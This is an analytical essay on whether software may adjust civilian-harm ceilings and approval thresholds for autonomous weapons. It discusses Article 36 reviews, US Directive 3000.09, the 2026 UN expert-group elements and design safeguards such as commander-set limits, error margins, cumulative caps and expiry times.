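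An autonomous weapon with a civilian-harm threshold that adjusts automatically clearly needs an Article 36 review, and the reviewers would have to examine the rule that adjusts the threshold as well as the warhead. It is less certain that Article 36 covers a headquarters program that only changes an approval threshold. Sari does not class decision support as a weapon, because it informs decisions without applying force. However, Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, meaning ways of fighting, and Human Rights Watch writes of an "AI-enabled method of warfare" when it discusses software that speeds up attacks. A program that lets junior officers approve many more strikes that endanger civilians might also be a method of warfare.

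A weapon that learns can also change after its legal review. Lawyers might review it when its ceilings on civilian deaths range from one to four, and three months later, after training on recent approvals, its highest ceiling might be eleven. The state could claim that no further review was due because it had not acquired anything new. That would defeat the purpose of the review, but Article 36 does not define how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. Human Rights Watch adds that tests give only a partial picture of how AI systems will behave, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

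### What American policy covers

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, which Sari was still citing in the summer of 2026, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and its use. A person does not have to approve each target, since the directive also covers autonomous weapons, which by definition select their own targets.

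The directive governs weapons, so it may cover some targeting aids if they are part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets an operator has selected. A separate planning program that only raises a colonel's approval threshold does not engage targets, so the requirement of appropriate judgement does not naturally extend to it.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that regulation has a gap where AI helps to develop targets. He wants the department to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting, from development to use. He thinks the department already applies such a standard in practice, though disjointedly.

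He also wants officials to stop asking whether there is a "human in the loop", because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only supervises it if the loop covers only speed and distance. Similarly, when software raises a civilian-harm threshold, an official could truthfully say that the colonel is still in the loop, even though the general no longer is. The phrase also sets no standard for how well the colonel must judge.

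American military law allows delegation between people. According to Ezekannagha, the Defense Department's law of war manual makes proportionality the commander's responsibility, but subordinates may make those decisions unless a superior directs otherwise. A lower-ranking officer can therefore lawfully approve strikes that a general used to review. The manual's rule concerns subordinates who can themselves be held to a duty of good faith, a condition that does not fit a program well.

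Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, reported in July that some senators were taking steps to restrict how the department develops and uses AI in its operations, and judged that important gaps in the protection of civilians remained. By November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for legislators to ask the department about AI in targeting and its safeguards against civilian harm. The most useful questions about civilian-harm thresholds would be whether any program can change one and which officer learns of the change.

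The cuts to civilian-harm staff and data funding that the inspector general reported in May 2026 make the effects of such a change harder to notice. No treaty requires a state to keep that staff or fund that data platform. But attackers must rely on reasonable expectations, and they can hardly correct their estimates if nobody collects the results. Kimberley Trapp, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, argues that states have a duty, in proportion to their resources, to develop the means of gathering information about targets. If she is right, a rich state that dismantles those means cannot excuse wrong estimates by ignorance alone. Her argument concerns information gathered before an attack, so applying it to records of past harm extends it, though only slightly if those records improve the next estimate.

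### The elements of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group worked on the elements of a possible instrument. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, recorded that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did. The group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026.

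The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the result a week later at a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records in an automatic transcript. He said the elements affirm that humanitarian law applies, require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with it, and set out how people are to exercise both. He said they also include measures on risk and accountability.

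The drafts reflect disagreement among states. The 5 June draft required that autonomous weapons "must only be used" in accordance with humanitarian law, including the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions; an earlier draft used "may only". Neither wording specifies who must weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The June draft also called for an appropriate level of human judgement and control, without implying constant direct human control, and stated that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines".

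That draft listed "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human" among the measures for operating these weapons, which came close to settling the dispute about delegation. But Sari points out that the phrase could mean either that a person must make every legal assessment or only that a person must be responsible for it. The chair's commentary did not resolve the ambiguity. It described human judgement and control as a concept specific to these weapons and needed to ensure compliance, not as an obligation under existing humanitarian law.

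The final text may differ from the June wording. The UN disarmament office's document list (UNODA, 2026) includes a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

Some governments also recorded how they interpreted the text. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated in the hours before adoption that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. It added that one provision leaves room for autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including navigation and self-protection. Türkiye did not mention harm ceilings, but a government that wanted to fix them in a weapon's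 settings could use similar language.

The characterisation of these weapons matters just as much for thresholds. The chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The characterisation covers a weapon if people specify only a category of targets and the weapon chooses which objects to attack. It would cover Schmitt's hypothetical weapon, which raises its ceiling for civilian harm when it finds a group of tanks. It would not cover a headquarters program that changes an approval threshold, because the program cannot engage a target. Even if states made every element binding law, they could still leave that program to national policy.

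### A mandate without a decision on binding law

Support for negotiations grew during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. In October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, its disarmament committee, approved a resolution in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Such a General Assembly resolution does not itself bind states, and decisions under the weapons convention still required consensus.

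The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that states gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is one possibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

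According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, while nearly 100 countries wanted a treaty quickly. Russia had said in September that existing law fully applied to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. It accepts that human control is important for obeying the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. Under this approach, a state could decide that setting a weapon's civilian-harm ceiling before launch was enough control.

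American policy also lets the amount of human judgement depend on the circumstances, but Directive 3000.09 at least requires designers to make judgement possible. A state can oppose a treaty without accepting that machines may decide what is excessive. But American and Russian opposition means that other states would have no new binding rule to invoke if either country's program raised a civilian-harm ceiling by itself, and they would have to argue from the 1977 rules or customary law.

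The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument at once. In comments on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) had supported the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. This ban could matter for learned ceilings, because a commander who cannot predict how many deaths a weapon's ceiling will allow by the end of its mission will struggle to show that she can anticipate the weapon's effects. The ICRC (2026) also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. These limits would reduce the number of cases in which a program had to assign a value to a target, though it would still have to do so for a tank parked beside a school.

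In September, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework in a statement to the expert group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). After the November conference, the organisation criticised governments for postponing the decision while military technology advanced.

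## Conditions under which automated adjustment could be permitted

No binding treaty governs autonomous weapons, so each armed force decides for itself whether software may change a civilian-harm threshold. The safest choice is to forbid such changes. Zając describes three ways to use autonomous weapons without automated adjustment, so conditions for permitting it matter only where his methods are too restrictive.

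### Doing without adjustment

Zając's simplest method is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. That covers most naval targets, almost all aerial ones and some on land, such as those in deserts and fortified zones. Amoroso objected that a weapon under such tight restrictions would be a "pointlessly expensive piece of weaponry". Zając replies that military planners most want control of the air and sea, and that the same jet could fly by itself over empty ocean and under remote control over a city. This answers the objection about expense, but it assumes that commanders know which areas are empty, and a desert track can fill with refugees a day after a town falls. Zając would also consider forbidding any attack that might cause more than negligible harm, which amounts to a fixed harm ceiling close to zero.

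A commander can also judge a particular strike in advance. For example, she decides how many civilian deaths destroying a rail junction would justify and sets that number as the weapon's limit. The weapon only estimates the harm and compares it with the limit. The junction may lose its importance before the weapon arrives, but Zając answers that pilots and submarine crews who are out of contact also act on old orders, and that the commander should authorise the strike only for as long as her judgement will hold. He adds that a pilot who wants the mission to go ahead may lower the harm estimate to fit the limit. Software doesn't have this motive, though Zając does not claim that it is free of other biases.

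For targets not identified beforehand, Zając proposes "price tags" that commanders attach to each class of equipment and revise every few days. Amoroso thinks that this trivialises proportionality by reducing it to quantities, and that it ignores knock-on effects such as the loss of clean water. Zając concedes that large operations need individual judgement. But he argues that destroying tanks and supply trucks is a matter of "taking pieces, not about winning chess games", and that every war contains tens of thousands of similar decisions of this kind. He adds that staffs can address knock-on effects by giving the weapon a map of waterworks and power stations that it must not endanger.

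This reply is convincing as long as the civilian-harm thresholds stay low. Low thresholds make the weapon pass up some justified attacks, and the main military reason for automated adjustment is to allow those attacks. The need is greatest when targets are fleeting, civilians are near and the weapon cannot reach its commander. The case for automated adjustment is weaker if there is even a poor radio link because, as Zając points out, the weapon could send its harm estimate in a small packet of data and wait for the commander's answer.

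### An upper limit from a named commander

Suppose an army still wants automated adjustment, and a brigadier sends autonomous weapons against enemy tanks in a valley with two villages. She sets the ordinary ceiling at three expected civilian deaths per attack and lets the software raise it as high as five if the tanks are massed. The higher ceiling applies only to attacks on tanks in this valley until noon the next day. Without those restrictions, the software might later apply a number she chose for an armoured assault to attacks on lorries near a market.

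The literature supports much of this. Zając wants price tags to apply within fixed limits of place and time. Schmitt expects operators to adjust the base ceiling for each phase of a war and each area, and the ICRC asks for similar restrictions on autonomous weapons in general. None of them specifically requires one officer to sign for the highest number the software may reach. That requirement follows from the argument that somebody must be able to answer for the deaths.

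Software could check that the brigadier gave the permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems to identifiable people or organisations and checking each act, as it happens, against a legal document that a computer can read. Such a check could establish that the brigadier had authorised a ceiling of five civilian deaths, but not that five deaths were acceptable.

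The brigadier must set the upper limit before she knows the circumstances of each attack. If she sets it low, her troops will complain about missed targets, so she may be tempted to set it high. A limit of fifty deaths for any tank would restrain almost nothing, even if it carried her name and applied only to one valley until a set time. Her superiors could guard against this by making her justify the upper limit as though every attack would cause that many deaths.

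### A short list of facts

Schmitt would let a weapon refine its ceiling only for "specified variables". A short list of variables lets the brigadier know what she has approved. If three yes-or-no facts can change the ceiling, she has only eight combinations to consider, but with ten facts there are 1,024, and she will probably approve a formula without looking at most of its results.

The software must also be able to measure each fact reliably. Suppose a program raises the ceiling for rocket launchers and correctly classifies 95 per cent of both launchers and lorries. If it assesses 100 launchers and 1,900 lorries, it will recognise 95 of the launchers but also mistake 95 lorries for launchers. Half of the vehicles that receive the higher ceiling will therefore be lorries. Testers need to report how often the program is right when it raises the ceiling, because the overall accuracy figure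 does not show this.

An enemy can also exploit the list. Schmitt says the only real risk of an autonomous weapon acting against its owner's intentions comes from tampering by enemies or hackers. But an enemy can change a ceiling without hacking. If it learns that massed tanks raise the ceiling, it can park inflatable tanks beside a village, draw an attack and film the civilians killed.

A closed list will always omit something important, such as a crew preparing to surrender. The brigadier can reduce this risk by having the software revert to its lowest ceiling, or alert her, whenever the situation does not fit the list. Some risk will remain because the software may not detect that anything is unusual.

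### Precautions before the ceiling

A higher ceiling on civilian deaths can remove the practical reason to look for a less harmful attack. Suppose a tank stands beside a farmhouse. An attack tonight would kill four people, but an attack after the family leaves for the fields at dawn would probably kill nobody. A ceiling of three would rule out attacking tonight, but the weapon could attack if the software had already raised the ceiling to five. The law would still require waiting if that was feasible, but checking whether four deaths is under the ceiling would not make the weapon wait.

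The remedy is to require the software to search for the least harmful feasible attack before it calculates a ceiling for the remaining harm. Schmitt maintains that every duty to take precautions applies in full to autonomous weapons. He would not let such a weapon rely on its own sensors alone if, for example, an available drone could measurably improve identification. Requiring the software to complete these precautions before it may adjust the ceiling extends his argument, though he does not propose that sequence himself.

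Zając is optimistic about machines here because an army can accept losing one, and so can send it closer for a better look or make it hold fire until the enemy shoots. These precautions take time, which will let some tanks escape. The army must accept some of these escapes but not all of them, because the law requires only feasible precautions.

### A margin for error

A casualty model that is right on average can still underestimate deaths when a weapon uses it to choose attacks, because a ceiling on estimated deaths selects the attacks for which the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 tanks, and an attack on any one of them would cause four expected deaths. The model estimates two deaths for 20 of the tanks, four for 60 and six for the other 20, so its average estimate is correct. With a ceiling of three, the weapon attacks only the 20 tanks with an estimate of two. The model predicts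 40 deaths from those attacks, but the true expectation is 80.

Testers should measure errors among the attacks whose estimated civilian deaths fall within the ceiling, rather than among all estimates. If those attacks cause twice as many deaths as predicted, the software should double each estimate before comparing it with the ceiling. An estimate of two then counts as four, and the weapon does not fire if four is above the ceiling. Raising the ceiling makes this check more important, because it permits attacks for which nobody has measured the errors in the estimates.

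Rare disasters need a separate limit, because doubling the average does not deal with them. If the brigadier accepts a 5 per cent chance of killing ten or more people in any one attack, and the weapons make 40 independent attacks at that limit, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 87 per cent. Cutting the limit to 1 per cent still leaves a chance of about 33 per cent.

Haque's view that attackers should refrain from doubtful attacks gives a moral basis for a margin but does not determine how wide it should be, and these calculations are illustrations. The margin also prevents the weapon from carrying out some lawful attacks. An army that finds this too restrictive can improve its estimates, which would let it narrow the margin without accepting more deaths.

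### A limit on the total

Each of 40 attacks in the valley might have an estimate of 2.5 civilian deaths. Each passes a ceiling of three, but together they are expected to kill 100 people:

40 × 2.5 = 100

It is possible that no officer has considered that figure. If the brigadier sets a limit of 30 expected deaths for the whole valley, the weapons stop after twelve attacks and someone must decide whether to continue.

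Neither Schmitt nor Zając asks for a cumulative limit, but this arithmetic supports one, and Israel's short-lived daily limit in October 2023 shows that an armed force can impose one. A total of 100 deaths is not necessarily excessive, because forty tanks might be leading an invasion, and stopping them all might be worth far more than 40 times the value of stopping one. But if the tanks form a single operation, the law allows planners to count its advantage as a whole only if they also count its harm as a whole, and at some point a person needs to compare the two totals.

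The main drawback of a cumulative limit is that its effect depends on the order in which targets appear. The weapons could reach the limit by attacking twelve tanks in a repair yard and then encounter a thirteenth that is firing on a hospital. The limit therefore works better as a point at which the brigadier must make a new decision than as an absolute ban. The opposite mistake would be to treat it as an allowance to use up, as Schmitt feared Israeli officers might do with their daily limit.

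The limit also has to apply to the whole operation, not to each weapon or unit, because three brigades with allowances of 30 each could together carry out attacks expected to kill 90 people in the same valley. If reports show that the first five attacks killed 20 people instead of the predicted 12.5, the remaining allowance should fall to ten, enough for four more attacks at the original estimate of 2.5 deaths each. Reliable counts of the dead often arrive too late for such a correction, which is another reason to leave a margin.

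### Expiry and a halt

Zając writes that a proportionality judgement has an "expiry date". A railway that supplies the enemy will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may become worthless within an hour. The Völkerrechtsblog post, which considers autonomous weapons lawful in principle, similarly advises commanders not to send them on long unsupervised missions or into unknown surroundings.

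An expiry time and a halt order prevent different accidents. If the enemy surrenders at ten in the morning, the brigadier can order the weapons to stop, but the order works only if the weapons receive it. If they don't, the expiry time stops them at noon. Zając compares a weapon that has not received notice of a surrender to soldiers who have not heard of it. The comparison is imperfect because the soldiers might still notice white flags.

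If the software keeps the last ceiling after noon, the permission has not really expired. At noon, the weapons should stop attacking wherever civilians may be present until the brigadier renews her order. She could also specify events that halt them before noon, such as a sensor failure or a sudden rise in the number of people in the villages. Blycha and colleagues argue on similar grounds that no responsible official could deploy an autonomous agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority.

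The enemy may learn to exploit these safeguards by jamming the radio link until noon, which would disable every weapon in the valley. A longer period would make jamming less effective but would also leave more time for the facts on which the ceiling is based to change.

### Records, tests and a second officer

In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, published an article about an officer who has ninety seconds to approve an AI-recommended strike and whose legal adviser has thirty. It suggests several procedures for units to try, including recording the model used for each such strike, its stated confidence, the evidence people used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. Units could also require a second officer to approve, within a time limit, any strike above a set level of expected harm. The article also recommends a new legal review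 whenever the model is updated, retrained or replaced, though it acknowledges that scholars still debate whether the law already requires this.

These proposals concern recommendations to strike, so an army would have to extend them to software that changes thresholds. If a strike was expected to kill four civilians and the ceiling was five, its record looks unremarkable. An investigator would also need to know that the ceiling had been three an hour earlier, what information led the software to raise it, and who had permitted the increase.

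Tests should also examine the change itself. Before the brigadier turns on the adjustment, her staff could run it on last month's targets and list every attack that it would have allowed but the old ceiling would not have. If the list has thirty attacks, she can read about each one. Zając argues that autonomous weapons may be used only if they have shown compliance in empirical tests, though he does not describe a test of this kind.

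Keeping records and running tests takes trained staff, who are usually scarce in wartime. A second officer can add very little in ninety seconds. If both officers see the same model's estimate, they may agree only because it misled them both. A second officer is more useful for reviewing a new ceiling hours before anyone applies it.

### Whether software may only lower a limit

A simpler rule would let software lower a threshold on its own but never raise it. Neither Schmitt nor Zając proposes this, although Zając comes close when he has weapons assign zero value to any military advantage they cannot assess. The reason for such a rule is that a mistaken reduction usually results in a missed target, which may appear again, while a mistaken increase can kill people.

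Schmitt's case for letting software raise a ceiling starts from his requirement that the base be very conservative. A weapon that could never go above such a base would not carry out many attacks that a reasonable commander would approve, and people can die as a result. If an attack on a rocket launcher would kill four people, and the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, a ceiling fixed at three may protect those four while many more die in the town.

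Another problem with a lowering-only rule is that programmers can satisfy it without changing any result. In the invented version of Schmitt's weapon, the ceiling runs from one death for a lone tank driving away to four for a massed tank heading to the front. A program can reach the same values by starting at one and adding, or by starting at four and only subtracting. The two versions behave differently when information is missing, for example when fog hides a lone tank that is driving away and the software cannot tell its direction or whether other tanks are near.

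| Program | Ceiling in clear weather | Ceiling in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at one and raises on evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Starts at four and lowers on evidence | 1 | 4 |

The program that can only lower its ceiling on civilian harm is the more dangerous one here. It protects civilians only if the commander would accept the starting ceiling for the least valuable target in the class, knowing nothing else about that target.

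The rule also has to cover what happens after a reduction. If software lowers the ceiling from three to zero while children are walking home from school, restoring it to three an hour later is an increase. If only a person may restore it, a few false alarms could leave every weapon in the valley at zero by the evening. If the software may restore it, detecting that the children have gone becomes as important as detecting that they are there.

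The American NCV is a precedent for requiring fresh human approval for any increase, since strikes above it went to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Drinkall, drawing on research by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, identifies the procedure as Sensitive Target Approval and Review and cites a reported limit of 35 for strikes in Afghan towns in 2008. This precedent shows that armed forces can operate under a fresh-approval requirement for planned strikes, but it is less informative about a weapon that finds a moving tank and has a minute to act.

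Too many requests can also make an officer's review less effective. If twenty weapons each send three requests an hour for a higher ceiling, one officer has a minute for each request and is likely to start accepting them without much checking. The army could assign more officers or allow fewer requests. In any case, it should treat no reply as a refusal, so that a busy officer or a broken radio never results in a higher ceiling.

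Lowering the ceiling on civilian harm is also a judgement, though opponents of automation might welcome a rule that lets software do only that. It ranks the civilians near the target above the soldiers or civilians whom the attack might have saved. It can also increase civilian harm. If a lower ceiling prevents a weapon from attacking a tank, troops under fire from the tank may call for artillery, which is less precise. Wrongly lowering the ceiling doesn't break the proportionality rule, as wrongly raising it could, because the rule forbids excessive attacks and never obliges anyone to attack. The brigadier should still decide which facts may lower the ceiling and answer for the consequences.

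Lowering an approval threshold raises fewer of these problems, because it only sends more proposed strikes to a senior officer, who can still approve them. But if the threshold falls from five expected civilian deaths to one, the officer might have to review sixty strikes a day instead of ten, and would have less attention for the strikes most dangerous to civilians.

### Four designs

The table compares four designs for the brigadier's weapons, using her ordinary ceiling of three and approved upper limit of five. Supporters and opponents of delegation have not judged these particular designs, so the table is based on the principles they have stated.

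| Design | Example | Supporter of delegation | Opponent of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering only | From three to one near a busy road | Accepts it, but regrets the lost attacks | Sees an improvement on a fixed ceiling, but may reject both |
| Raising within the approved limit | From three to five for massed tanks | Accepts it if the variables are reliable | Accepts it, if at all, only after a person has assessed attacks at five |
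| Raising beyond the approved limit | From five to eight for an unusually large group | Should demand a new human decision | Rejects it |
| Learning from past approvals | To eight, because officers usually accepted eight last month | Divided, with Zając against | Rejects it |

A supporter can accept the lowering design if the starting ceiling is suitable for an ordinary tank and somebody reviews the reductions. An opponent who follows Heyns rejects the weapon whatever its ceiling, because no person makes a new decision before each attack. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) objects more broadly to fixed numbers, holding that nobody can determine proportionality in advance with absolute arithmetic values and that the judgement is meant to be difficult because lives are at stake. Someone with this view would consider the brigadier's original ceiling of three a mistake, and a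 ceiling of one a less deadly version of the same mistake.

The conditions make the most difference when the weapon can raise its ceiling within an approved limit. A short list of facts, a margin, a cumulative limit and an expiry time give a supporter nearly everything that Schmitt asked for. An opponent who accepts the ICRC's position could agree only if the brigadier had assessed the attacks that a ceiling of five would permit. She can do that in general terms for massed tanks in open fields, but not for a particular group that will stop outside a clinic tomorrow morning. The opponent could still ask for a call to the brigadier whenever civilians are near, but then the weapon would no longer raise its ceiling alone in the cases where that matters.

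Raising the ceiling beyond the approved limit defeats the purpose of having one. This holds even in an emergency in which the radio fails and an unexpectedly large armoured column is advancing on a city, because the brigadier could have foreseen that emergency in general terms and approved eight deaths for it. If she considered the case and refused, raising the ceiling would override her decision, and if she never considered it, nobody has accepted eight deaths. The defensible design is for the software to request a higher ceiling and leave it at five until a person answers.

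Supporters disagree about whether machines should learn from past approvals. Zając reports that Arkin and the legal scholar Jeroen van den Boogaard entertained the idea of machines that learn to imitate human judgements of proportionality. Zając doubts that there are enough good examples to learn from and sees no reason to use machine learning where people can give direct instructions. Dorsey quotes an ICRC warning that if developers train algorithms on "overly permissive targeting rules", civilians will die faster and in greater numbers.

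An upper limit only partly fixes the learning design. If the limit is five and officers have often approved five, the learned ceiling will settle at five for every tank, and the ordinary ceiling of three will no longer apply. An army could instead let the program analyse past approvals, freeze the results and give them to the brigadier as a list of proposed values with the cases behind each one. The weapon would then select only from the values she approved and would no longer learn. This should satisfy a supporter of delegation, while an opponent would have the same objections as to any other fixed list.

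These verdicts change if the number is an approval threshold. Opponents can no longer object that no person judged the attack, because an officer still assesses every strike. Dorsey's worry about anchoring remains, since a colonel may regard five deaths as normal once the software lets him approve them without asking the brigadier. Supporters have less need of the automation, because if a colonel has time to assess a strike, he often has time to ask the brigadier for approval.

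### Whether the conditions should become law

No treaty requires an armed force to give a threshold an expiry time, limit the total or record each change. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to why and how the law of war itself may need to change. They have mostly asked whether autonomous weapons can comply with the existing rules and whether a weapons treaty should restrict them. Martin thinks states are unlikely to prohibit these weapons, and that the weapons would probably have difficulty applying the proportionality rule reliably and predictably in certain settings. He therefore defends adjustments to the law that would keep their use within its core principles.

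His subject is weapons, but the argument also applies to thresholds. The present rule depends on whether the expected harm of an attack was excessive, and experts differ widely on that question. An army with strict conditions and an army with none could both insist that every attack in the valley was reasonable. If the law required the conditions, investigators could establish definite facts, such as whether the brigadier's permission had expired or whether the software had exceeded five.

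Schmitt was sceptical of new restrictions in 2013 because he thought existing law already dealt with the critics' concerns. He also thought a ban would be premature, since no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. The Völkerrechtsblog post, by contrast, argues that armed forces already use autonomous weapons lawfully and that the important question is how best to regulate them. In any case, arguments against banning a weapon are only weak arguments against rules on how its civilian-harm threshold may change.

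Legal conditions could also do harm if armies treated meeting them as proof that an attack was proportionate. An officer might reason that the limit was valid, the log was complete and the total was below 30, so the deaths must have been acceptable. A new rule would have to state plainly that meeting the conditions does not make an attack proportionate, as the American instruction did for its casualty estimates.

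An army can write the same conditions into its own rules of engagement without waiting for a treaty. That approach is weaker when allies fight together. The officer in The Cove's article is using a partner's model and intelligence, and has to ask the legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" If the partner's software had also raised the threshold, the officer's army could approve a strike under a threshold that nobody in that army had set, even if its own conditions were the strictest in the coalition.
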